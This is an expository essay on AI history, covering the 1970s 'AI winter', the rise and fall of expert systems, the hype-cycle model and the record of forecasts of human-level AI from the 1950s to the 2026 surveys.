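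American AI was vulnerable because it depended so heavily on military funding. Most federal support came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, originally ARPA) and other defence bodies, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In the 1960s, ARPA gave well-connected laboratories generous sums without formal competitive review or specific deliverables. Congress made this harder during the Vietnam War by requiring military research to have a military purpose. The Portal Wiki dates this rule, known as the Mansfield Amendment, to November 1969 and quotes its requirement of "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Haigh instead cites 1973 legislation that explicitly restricted ARPA. DARPA managers softened the effect on computing until about the mid-1970s by describing computer research in terms of its applications,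 according to Nilsson's *Understanding Queries and Signals* (2013).

### Growth in the 1970s

These events hurt machine translation, British AI and probably the American laboratories with the largest ARPA contracts. If the whole field had gone through a winter, there should be signs of it elsewhere too, and Haigh looked for them in two places.

SIGART, the AI group within the ACM, a large society for computing professionals, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. Its membership grew about 23% a year in what should have been the worst years of the AI winter, compared with about 19% a year before the Lighthill report. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

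The other was Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears in a large collection of printed English. "Artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. Growth in its use had stalled in the mid-1960s, which histories usually describe as a golden age.

Neither measure tracks funding, and an "AI winter" is partly a fall in funding. SIGART could have grown while the big grants shrank, since joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory. Printed mentions also include attacks on AI, and critics published a series of books in these years. But other evidence, like Haigh's data, suggests that the field grew. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the 1977 international AI conference, at least seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977, and researchers founded a national association in 1979. The most likely explanation is that a few elite laboratories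 and much of British AI had a bad decade while the field around them grew. Haigh suggests that AI researchers came to remember the whole decade as bad because people from the elite laboratories gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs.

Repetition may have helped as well. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) collects 16 illustrations of AI's "summers" and "winters" and redraws them on one scale, setting each chart's highest point to +10 and its lowest to −10. This gives every chart a deep winter, even if its author meant to show only a mild dip. The combined chart is a useful record of how people draw the history of AI, but it can't show how severe any winter was.

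### The boom of the 1980s

There is much less dispute about the next boom, in expert systems. They looked like a product that companies would buy, and XCON's reported savings seemed to confirm this. Estimates of investment in 1985 are typically around $1 billion, according to Senator. Start-ups sold consulting, expensive workstations designed to run the AI language Lisp, and "shells", which were expert systems with the rules taken out. Peter Hart, a researcher turned entrepreneur, remembered that a new venture seemed to form every week.

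Governments spent heavily because they feared falling behind. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a high-profile national computing programme, included work on computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who pioneered expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the US government invested massively. He had co-founded three companies, so he had a commercial interest in being believed. His campaign was very successful, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. Britain launched its own programme, Alvey, and Europe launched ESPRIT.

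DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. The agency promised Congress direct military applications and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. Its plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were sufficient and would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved.

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel by describing a worst case in which, within five years, autonomous vehicles would "fail to roll", the Fifth Generation project would achieve nothing, every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI winter", a phrase modelled on "nuclear winter". He thought neither this scenario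 nor a milder version was very likely.

Another panellist, Roger Schank, explained how such a collapse might come about. Large companies were setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained researchers to fill them, so many groups consisted of people who had only read a book on AI. When the groups produced less than expected, company presidents would complain to top Defense Department officials. Schank added that this could happen even if the people were good and the technology sound, because the work might take years longer than expected. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was more optimistic. He thought the officials in charge were level-headed and that government funding tended to continue once it had started.

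DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. In a passage Haigh quotes from *Strategic Computing* (2002), Roland and Shiman write that the agency's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and moved to high-performance numerical computing. Budget cuts were partly responsible. Some of the work, including the speech recognition research, had gone well, and a DARPA-funded group at Carnegie Mellon had laid an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

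In McDermott's scenario, every start-up failed within five years, but two of the best known, Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation, lasted until other firms bought them in the late 1990s. Still, AI did decline overall. By 2010, "artificial intelligence" appeared in print less than a third as often as at its peak. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls continuing worry about a winter in 1993–95. Accounts differ on when the winter ended. Senator puts the end in the mid-1990s, while Haigh describes a slump of two decades. The winter may not have been worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

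### Why databases sold and expert systems did not

Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time as expert systems. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted. University and company laboratories built impressive prototypes of both, and start-ups brought them to customers. Work on each earned Turing Awards, computing's highest honour. Yet Oracle, the best-known database company, became one of the most successful businesses in the world, while the market for expert-system software collapsed.

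Senator argues that expert-system shells were not a viable product because buyers had to supply the knowledge themselves. A company that bought a shell had to extract rules from its experts and then keep specialists to maintain them, as DEC did for XCON. Database programs were also sold empty, but their buyers already had orders, invoices and staff records to put in them. Most of the cost of an expert system lay in acquiring the knowledge, so customers wanted software that already contained the knowledge for their trade.

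Even an expert system that worked might save little time. Senator notes that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job. If it takes a tenth of the working day, a program that diagnosed every patient instantly and correctly would free at most a tenth of the doctor's time. In many businesses, the bigger problem was keeping shared records up to date. Several agents may change one airline reservation over several days, and each needs the current version, which a database can provide. An expert system is useful there only if it connects closely to the database.

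Lisp workstations failed because they could not keep up with the general-purpose workstations that companies such as Sun and Apollo sold to far more customers.

Expert systems also had technical problems. They gave unreliable answers at the edge of their knowledge and could not learn when the world changed. Still, much of the commercial failure came from selling them as complete products. Oracle and other database companies later added rule processing to their software as one feature among many.

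### The hype cycle

People often describe such episodes with the hype cycle, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995 and that is supposed to trace expectations of a technology over time. On this curve, expectations climb from an "innovation trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rise along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity".

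Pitkäranta and Hyvönen explain that the hype cycle curve combines a bell-shaped curve of excitement with an S-shaped curve of technical maturity, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. If the hype cycle is the sum of the two, it falls only when excitement drops faster than maturity rises. For example, if excitement drops by 5 points a year and maturity rises by 2, the sum falls by 3 and there is a trough. If maturity rises by 6 instead, the sum keeps climbing and there is no trough. If maturity never rises much above zero, the sum sinks back to about where it began and there is no plateau.

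The same formula can therefore produce a boom and bust, a steady climb or a passing fad, depending on numbers that nobody knows in advance. The meaning of a "point" is also unclear, because excitement and technical maturity have no common unit.

This makes the curve easy to fit to a technology's history afterwards but hard to use for prediction. Neural networks and software agents have each been through the cycle several times, so Pitkäranta and Hyvönen treat the history of AI as many overlapping cycles. That is reasonable, but enough overlapping curves can match almost any history. It is also unclear what would prove the model wrong. A technology whose reputation is falling may be in the trough or may be finished, and Haigh mentions blockchain and Web 3.0 in Communications of the ACM as buzzwords that came and went. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen say that only genuinely useful technologies climb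 out of the trough, but this is little help in judging a technology that is still in it. They concede that research on the hype cycle gives firms limited guidance on when to invest or leave.

Senator places generative AI just short of the peak. Nobody can confirm a peak until expectations have fallen, so his placement is not evidence that they will. He also offers a simpler scheme in which a boom can end in disillusionment, as the expert systems boom did; in realism, when enthusiasm subsides slowly as people learn what the technology is good for; or in "explosion", when the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as he thinks the internet did. He expects something like realism for language models but says he cannot rule out the other two outcomes.

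### How the present boom differs

Haigh's comparison of the two eras and Senator's figures show roughly what has changed. The figures are unaudited. The 1985 sum is a loose estimate, and the two 2024 figures, which Senator takes from Stanford's AI Index, cover all kinds of AI.

| | Expert systems, 1980s | Language models, 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments, with some private investors and large firms | Mostly investors and technology companies |
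| What vendors sell | Empty shells, Lisp workstations, consulting | Trained models and services built on them |
| Investment in one year | About $1 billion (1985) | More than $252 billion (2024) |
| Use | Rare outside laboratories | 78% of organisations, in at least one function (2024) |

US prices roughly tripled between 1985 and 2024, so in real terms investment was about 80 times as large. The adoption figure is less impressive than it looks, because a company counts as a user even if only one department uses AI for a single purpose. Senator also cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. The two percentages are compatible if most organisations have found some use for AI but few have yet changed how they work. In early 2025, Haigh wrote in Communications of the ACM that few if any companies had shown major savings from generative AI,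 and that faith in AGI was driving the investment.

The most important difference between the expert-system and language-model booms is what vendors sell. A customer who bought an expert-system shell had to supply the knowledge, which was the expensive part. A language model has already learned a great deal from text, some of it wrong, so a customer can try it the same day. Language models therefore don't share the main commercial weakness of expert systems, though they may share others. For example, a model that drafts letters well still saves little if drafting letters is a small part of the job.

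Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was so exposed to changes in government funding: most work took place in a few laboratories, it needed expensive computers, and it had no products with clear commercial potential. AI now has such products, but most work is still concentrated in a few organizations, which are now companies that depend on investors rather than laboratories that depend on ARPA. The work also still needs expensive computers, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million.

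### Would a crash mean that deep learning had failed?

Investment in AI could collapse even if the technology works. Railways transformed the United States in the second half of the nineteenth century, but European investors funded far too many of them, and J.P. Morgan made a fortune in the 1880s by consolidating struggling lines cheaply. Investors in the 1990s were right that the internet would be important, but they bid the network equipment maker Cisco up to the highest valuation of any company in March 2000. By early 2025 it was no longer among the top 50, although its sales and profits had grown. Haigh concludes that investors in generative AI will surely be disappointed even if the technology lives up to its promise. The examples show that this can happen, but a few famous bubbles are too little evidence for "surely".

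Funding and popularity have not been reliable signs of whether an AI method works. Neural networks recovered after years out of favour, while expert systems did not. In the 1970s, the AI community grew even though its general-purpose methods were disappointing.

Machine translation is the most instructive case. Funding collapsed and the methods of the time were inadequate, but the goal was achievable. Computers now translate ordinary text usefully, with methods that learn from large collections of writing. In 1966 Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, agreed with ALPAC that machine translation was useless without human editing, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. He wrote that basic knowledge was missing and that it was "anybody's guess how soon this knowledge can be obtained".

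A crash in AI investment would therefore be weak evidence on whether deep learning lacks something essential. But if scaling is enough, progress depends on money for ever larger models, and a crash could stop the attempt before anyone knew whether it would have worked. A quieter period might even help if new ideas are needed, since some of them may be cheap to explore. During the long slump that followed expert systems, AI turned towards probability and large collections of data, and Haigh argues in a Communications of the ACM column on those years that the field became more interesting once people had stopped caring about it.

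## What did researchers forecast before deep learning?

Researchers published dates for human-level AI, and some of the early ones are famous for being wrong. Most people know these forecasts only from one-sentence quotations. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down many of the originals. Some were as bold as their reputation, but others made narrower claims when read in context, and Marvin Minsky may never have made the boldest forecast attributed to him.

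### Simon's predictions

In November 1957, the year after the Logic Theorist, Herbert Simon said in a talk that the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create". He expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in what he called a visible future. He gave no date for that, but he predicted four narrower achievements within ten years: a computer would become world chess champion, a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music of real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would be computer programs or statements about such programs.

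Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, checked progress on the chess and theorem forecasts with two years left. Simon, Newell and Shaw's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A geometry program had proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and a leading cyberneticist had praised it for finding a proof that he believed the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof compares the triangle with its mirror image. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are identical and the base angles must be equal. Dreyfus found that historians credited the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. Herbert Gelernter, the program's author, had written in 1960 that hardly an expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but in 1963 they were not.

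Simon's chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, thirty years after the deadline.

Simon's other well-known forecast, from 1960, was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". (The wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* dates it to 1965, which moves the deadline to 1985.) In the next sentence, he explained that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or repair 10 boilers in a day, while a person can process 10 invoices or repair 5 boilers. The machine is better at both jobs. But repairing a boiler takes the machine as long as processing 10 invoices, and takes the person only as long as processing 2, so it makes sense for the person to repair boilers.

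Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it unclear whether Simon meant anything like human-level AI. This defends Simon only in part, because comparative advantage would determine who does the work even if machines could do all of it. Simon's technical claim had no exceptions, and it was wrong. But the context does rule out the common idea that he expected machines to have replaced everyone by 1980.

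### Good and Minsky

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, expected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design better machines and so set off an "explosion" in science. His forecasts are unusually informative because he gave margins of error and revised his dates.

| Written | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", if anyone built one within a century | About 1979 (1972–1989) |
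| 1962 | An explosion of machine-led science | 1978 |
| 1965 | A machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More likely than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | The same | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Between 1959 and 1970, Good moved his central date about 15 years later, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1959. In 1962 he also guessed the cost at between $50 million and $5 billion.

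In 1962, Good reasoned differently from most early optimists, many of whom thought that anyone who understood how great chess is played would understand the core of human thought. He pointed out that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, and that only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He suggested that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. If he was right, success at board games was poor evidence that human-level AI was near, though he still expected it within 16 years.

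Minsky was more guarded about dates. In 1961 Minsky, who was 33 and would live until 2016, said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his and his colleagues' lifetimes. In 1967 he went further and wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

Histories of AI more often quote a forecast from *Life* magazine. In a November 1970 article about the robot Shakey, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. According to the quote, the machine would educate itself, reach genius level within months, and soon have incalculable powers.

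Minsky denied having said this and, according to the historian Pamela McCorduck, wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach, said that many direct quotes in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. He added that Darrach described watching Shakey hurry between offices, although the team had been changing computers and had demonstrated nothing. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

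Minsky objected to the quotation when the article appeared, years before anyone could know that the forecast would fail, so its failure was not his motive. The case against the quotation rests on later accounts of his rebuttal and on Darrach's other mistakes, because Muehlhauser had not found a copy of the rebuttal itself. This evidence is still enough to make the quotation a poor guide to what Minsky believed. But Minsky did write the 1967 statement, and it shows that he expected far too much.

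### The doubters

John McCarthy gave the widest range, five to 500 years. In 1977 a journalist quoted him as saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, specifically "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. Most forecasters didn't distinguish between these two kinds of work. McCarthy was sure that the large engineering effort had to wait for new ideas, and he declined to guess when they would come. He may have become cautious because his own earlier hopes had failed. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

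In a 1961 panel discussion, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that translation and pattern recognition might require a new type of computer, in which groups of components performed each function together and no single component had a simple job. He said inventing it might take "very penetrating insights". In 1963 he wrote that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, and that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

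Shannon's imagined computer resembles a deep network, in which people can rarely tell what a single weight does. He was right that the programs of 1961 lacked something basic, and roughly right about what they lacked. But deep networks run on conventional digital chips, so he was wrong to think a new type of computer might be needed.

At the same panel, Minsky bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read print faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser concludes from such exchanges that Simon and Minsky failed to persuade many of their contemporaries. He also warns that most early AI papers contain no forecast, and that sceptics had less reason to publish one.

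A survey from 1972 is the best check on this. Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory the Lighthill report damaged a year later, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. They estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

- 27% expected it within 20 years.
- 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years.
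- 42% expected it to take more than 50 years.

If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median respondent expected human-level AI in about 2014. The 27% figure may be too high. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015) quotes a summary by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in which almost all respondents expected human-level AI to take more than 20 years. The two accounts may differ only in how they treat people who answered "20 years".

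On either reading, most specialists in 1972 did not share the optimism of the famous quotations. The survey cannot show what they would have said in 1960, before a decade of disappointments. The respondents also apparently did not state how confident they were.

### Did new methods bring earlier dates?

Heuristic search encouraged early forecasts. In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon cited their experience with logic and chess when they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give them the problem-solving power they needed. Muehlhauser found that optimism about human-level AI was concentrated between 1956 and 1973, when heuristic search and related methods dominated the field.

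Expert systems attracted far more money than heuristic search had, but investors and researchers were mostly excited about narrow products. In a 1984 *Fortune* article, Minsky and Roger Schank argued that expert systems relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper. They thought real advances would have to wait for new breakthroughs. Patrick Winston of MIT had told *Fortune* in 1982 that researchers were "being whipsawed by our history" and that romantic expectations would end in disappointment again.

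The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser used contains only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Two are by Moravec and one is by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolate from computer power, so none depends on expert systems. There was also no visible burst of forecasts after the revival of neural networks in 1986 or the spread of probabilistic methods.

The apparent lack of forecasts from this period is partly due to gaps in the collection. McCarthy's "five to 500 years" dates from this period, as does a 1985 forecast by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, which appears in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. Solomonoff estimated that a general theory of intelligence would take one to fifty years. Building a machine that could solve problems almost as well as a person in some technical professions would then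 take another ten or fifteen years, for a total range of 1996 to 2050. Like McCarthy, he attributed nearly all the uncertainty to finding the ideas.

Only one of these advances clearly led researchers to predict earlier dates for human-level AI, and the evidence for that one comes from a handful of people. Researchers may have kept optimistic dates to themselves afterward because their field had just lost credibility, so their silence does not show that they expected human-level AI to take longer.

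### Forecasts from computer power

When dated forecasts became common again in the 1990s, many were based on hardware trends. Forecasters estimated how many operations per second the brain performs (B), found how many an affordable computer performed at the time (C), and assumed that computers would keep doubling in power every T years. An affordable computer would then match the brain's operations per second after T × log₂(B/C) years.

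If the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, a computer performs 10⁹, and computing power doubles every 18 months, the computer will match the brain after about 17 doublings, or 25 years. If the brain performs a thousand times as many operations, the computer needs only ten more doublings, or another 15 years. Such a large error moves the date only modestly, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. The calculation also estimates only when the hardware will be fast enough, so the forecaster still has to guess when anyone will know how to program it.

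The forecasts in AI Impacts' list deal with that second step in different ways. Those by Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, and Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, are about a "singularity", meaning a runaway improvement in machine intelligence.

| Forecaster | Made | Date given | What the forecast needs besides hardware trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1978 | From about 1988 | Software development keeps pace |
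| David Waltz | 1988 | About 2037 | Perhaps 20 years' work after the hardware arrives in 2017 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Before 2023 | Little |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | Improved hardware speeds up its own improvement |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | Understanding of how to write the software grows exponentially |
| Moravec | 2009 | Well before 2050 | Computers comparable to animal brains are a guide to progress |

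Moravec's first date passed with nothing close to human-level AI, and no singularity occurred in 2021 or 2023. Waltz's and Kurzweil's dates are still in the future. A few forecasters of the time based their predictions on other grounds. In 2009 Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind, estimated 2028 based on the work remaining in neuroscience and AI. In 2007 the entrepreneur Peter Voss predicted human-level AI in less than ten years because he thought other researchers had chosen needlessly difficult approaches.

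Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, objected to arguments of the form "Moore's law hence AI", which rely on the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. They distinguished "grind", progress that comes with enough work and money, from "insight". People can predict grind fairly well, but insight is much harder to predict. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, because mathematicians seldom try to guess when someone will solve such a problem. A hardware forecast treats AI as pure grind, so it is sound only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed, which many forecasters had not done.

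Muehlhauser made the same point with honeybees. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a bee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build tiny robots that find their own energy and cooperate to build a home. He gave hardware extrapolations very little weight. The extrapolations agreed quite well with expert opinion, but he suspected that many experts had absorbed Moravec's and Kurzweil's numbers, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

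The hardware forecasters were right that computing power mattered, since neural networks needed far more of it than computers in the 1980s could provide. But this does not show that they could use the amount of computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala tested this old joke against 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had collected from the literature since 1950 for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these predictions, 95 implied a date for human-level AI.

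Few of the 95 gave a clear date, so Armstrong had to choose one for each. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he explains that he took the midpoint of any range. By that rule, "five to 500 years" becomes 252 years, which hides McCarthy's uncertainty. If someone gave a date only for a superintelligent or a partly capable machine, Armstrong used that date without adjusting it.

About a third of the forecasts predicted that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years (21 of the 62 that the paper attributed to experts, and 13 of the 33 it attributed to non-experts). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage, and that current forecasts probably shared the errors of past ones. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12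 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala, who accept the correction, had apparently misread a column for forecasts that relied on "expert authority" without further argument, so an expert who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the experts.

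Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they actually did, with "AGI researchers" meaning people who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecast dates now look quite different, although some of the groups are tiny. This difference doesn't show that the experts' dates are better. The similarity between failed and current forecasts is also weaker evidence than it seems. A 40-year forecast could have failed by 2012 only if made before 1972, so any list of failed forecasts is bound to consist mostly of short ones.

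Forecasts still cluster, but less strongly. Muehlhauser judged by eye that the median forecast date had moved back by about one year per calendar year. He suggested that people with no clear idea pick a date 10 to 50 years away, because a sooner date seems rash without a known path and a later one seems overconfident. A receding date can be rational. Someone who gives the decisive breakthrough a 3% chance each year should, every year until it comes, put the even-odds date about 23 years ahead.

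The earliest forecasts gave even shorter timelines. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that six forecasts from before 1980 all fell below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Forecasts from before and after 2000 otherwise look similar, which is unsurprising because most were made within the same twenty years.

### Whose forecasts survived

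AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 forecasts to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries. Muehlhauser sorted the remaining forecasts by origin and counted 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011–2012, and 29 others. The "29" is probably a slip for 19, because the counts add up to 75 instead of 65, and he wrote that the first three groups made up about 70% of the total, which fits 46 out of 65.

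The larger problem is that the collectors and the forecasters moved in the same circles. MIRI paid for the search and had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky belonged to the group of 1990s futurists. A search by people from the machine-learning community might have found quite different forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that by 2018 AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI. The 65 are about 5% of that number and far from a random sample.

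Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also reach people who would never volunteer a date. Muehlhauser knew of no surveys between 1972 and 2005. AI Impacts compared surveys after that gap with public statements by similar people and found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later.

| Survey | Who answered | Median year for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge | 26 technology experts | 2085 |
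| AI@50 | People at a conference on AI's fiftieth anniversary | 2056 |
| AGI-09 | People at a 2009 AGI conference | 2040 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | People at a 2011 conference on AGI's effects | 2050 |
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2062 |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2031 |

Kruel asked AGI researchers and other AI researchers much the same questions at about the same time, yet the AGI researchers expected human-level AI 31 years earlier. The AGI researchers may have known more about the problem. But people who think general AI is close are also more likely to choose to work on it, and these surveys are not enough to separate the two explanations.

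## How have forecasts moved since 2012?

Unlike scattered forecasts, repeated surveys can show whether researchers are changing their minds. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which asked machine-learning researchers about HLMI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Between the first and last surveys, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2042. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but published in September 2026.

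The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an earlier survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked people at two conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the most-cited AI authors when machines would carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results.

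The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, revises its forecasts every few months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely solely on AI for its research than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

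| Forecast | Made | Who answered | What they dated | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2040 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 authors, two venues | HLMI | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 authors, two venues | HLMI | 2059 or 2060 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 authors, six venues | HLMI | 2047 |
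| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 authors, six venues | HLMI | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 researchers | AGI, at a well-trained person's level | About 2029 |
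| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | The update's authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The Cybernews date is an estimate from grouped answers. "Venues" are conferences and journals.

The dates in the last column are for different milestones, so they do not form a single moving forecast. The 21-year increase between the first two rows does not necessarily mean that researchers became more pessimistic just after AlexNet. Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions at an ordinary standard, while AI Impacts asked about every task, done better and more cheaply than people do it, and the two surveys reached different people. A superhuman AI researcher could exist long before HLMI, so the 2027 and 2042 forecasts at the other end of the table do not necessarily conflict.

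The Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and its median expert put the chance of that at 80%. A conditional even-odds date of 2050 therefore implies a chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the even-odds date would be later without the condition.

### Fewer years left

The AI Impacts series is the best source for tracking changes in opinion because its questions stayed almost the same. Each round also asked some people when every occupation would be fully automatable.

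| Asked | Every task (HLMI) | Years left | Every occupation | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

AI Impacts revised its 2022 result, so two figures are in use. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave a preliminary date of 2059, 37 years away. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the next survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues gave the 2022 date as 2060, according to the extracts in Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey*. They therefore describe their own date of 2047 as 13 years earlier than the 2022 result, although it is 12 years before the preliminary date.

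In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. Nearly all of that change came after the 2022 survey. Eight years also passed, so the expected wait fell by 27 years. If respondents had always put human-level AI 20 years away, their forecast would have moved later, from 2036 to 2044.

The 2042 forecast could still be wrong. If the 2024 respondents were right, the 2016 respondents were 19 years too late, and the next survey could differ from this one by just as much. Repeated changes in the same direction can also be a sign that forecasters are reacting too slowly. Someone who says 2042 today but expects to say 2037 next year already has reason to choose an earlier date. Three changes are too few to prove that researchers react too slowly, but others have noticed this pattern too. When several forecasters moved their dates sharply in November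 2026, the blogger Zvi told them in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago."

The survey dates also come from an average of all the forecasts, rather than from a typical respondent's answer. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, showing how the probability of HLMI rises over time, then averages the curves and finds where the average reaches 50%. Suppose three people give HLMI a 90%, 40% and 20% chance by 2045. The first person's confidence raises the average to 50%, so the group's date is 2045, even though the other two think HLMI will probably take longer.

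### Every task or every occupation

In the latest round, respondents gave machines even odds of being able to do every task by 2042, but even odds of being able to do every occupation only by 2098. This makes little sense, because occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. If anything, machines should be able to do every occupation first, since some tasks are not part of anyone's job.

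*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. That explanation doesn't fit the question AI Impacts asked, which was when all occupations would be *automatable*, meaning that machines could be built to do them, not when employers would replace everyone. A society that chose to keep human judges forever could still meet that definition.

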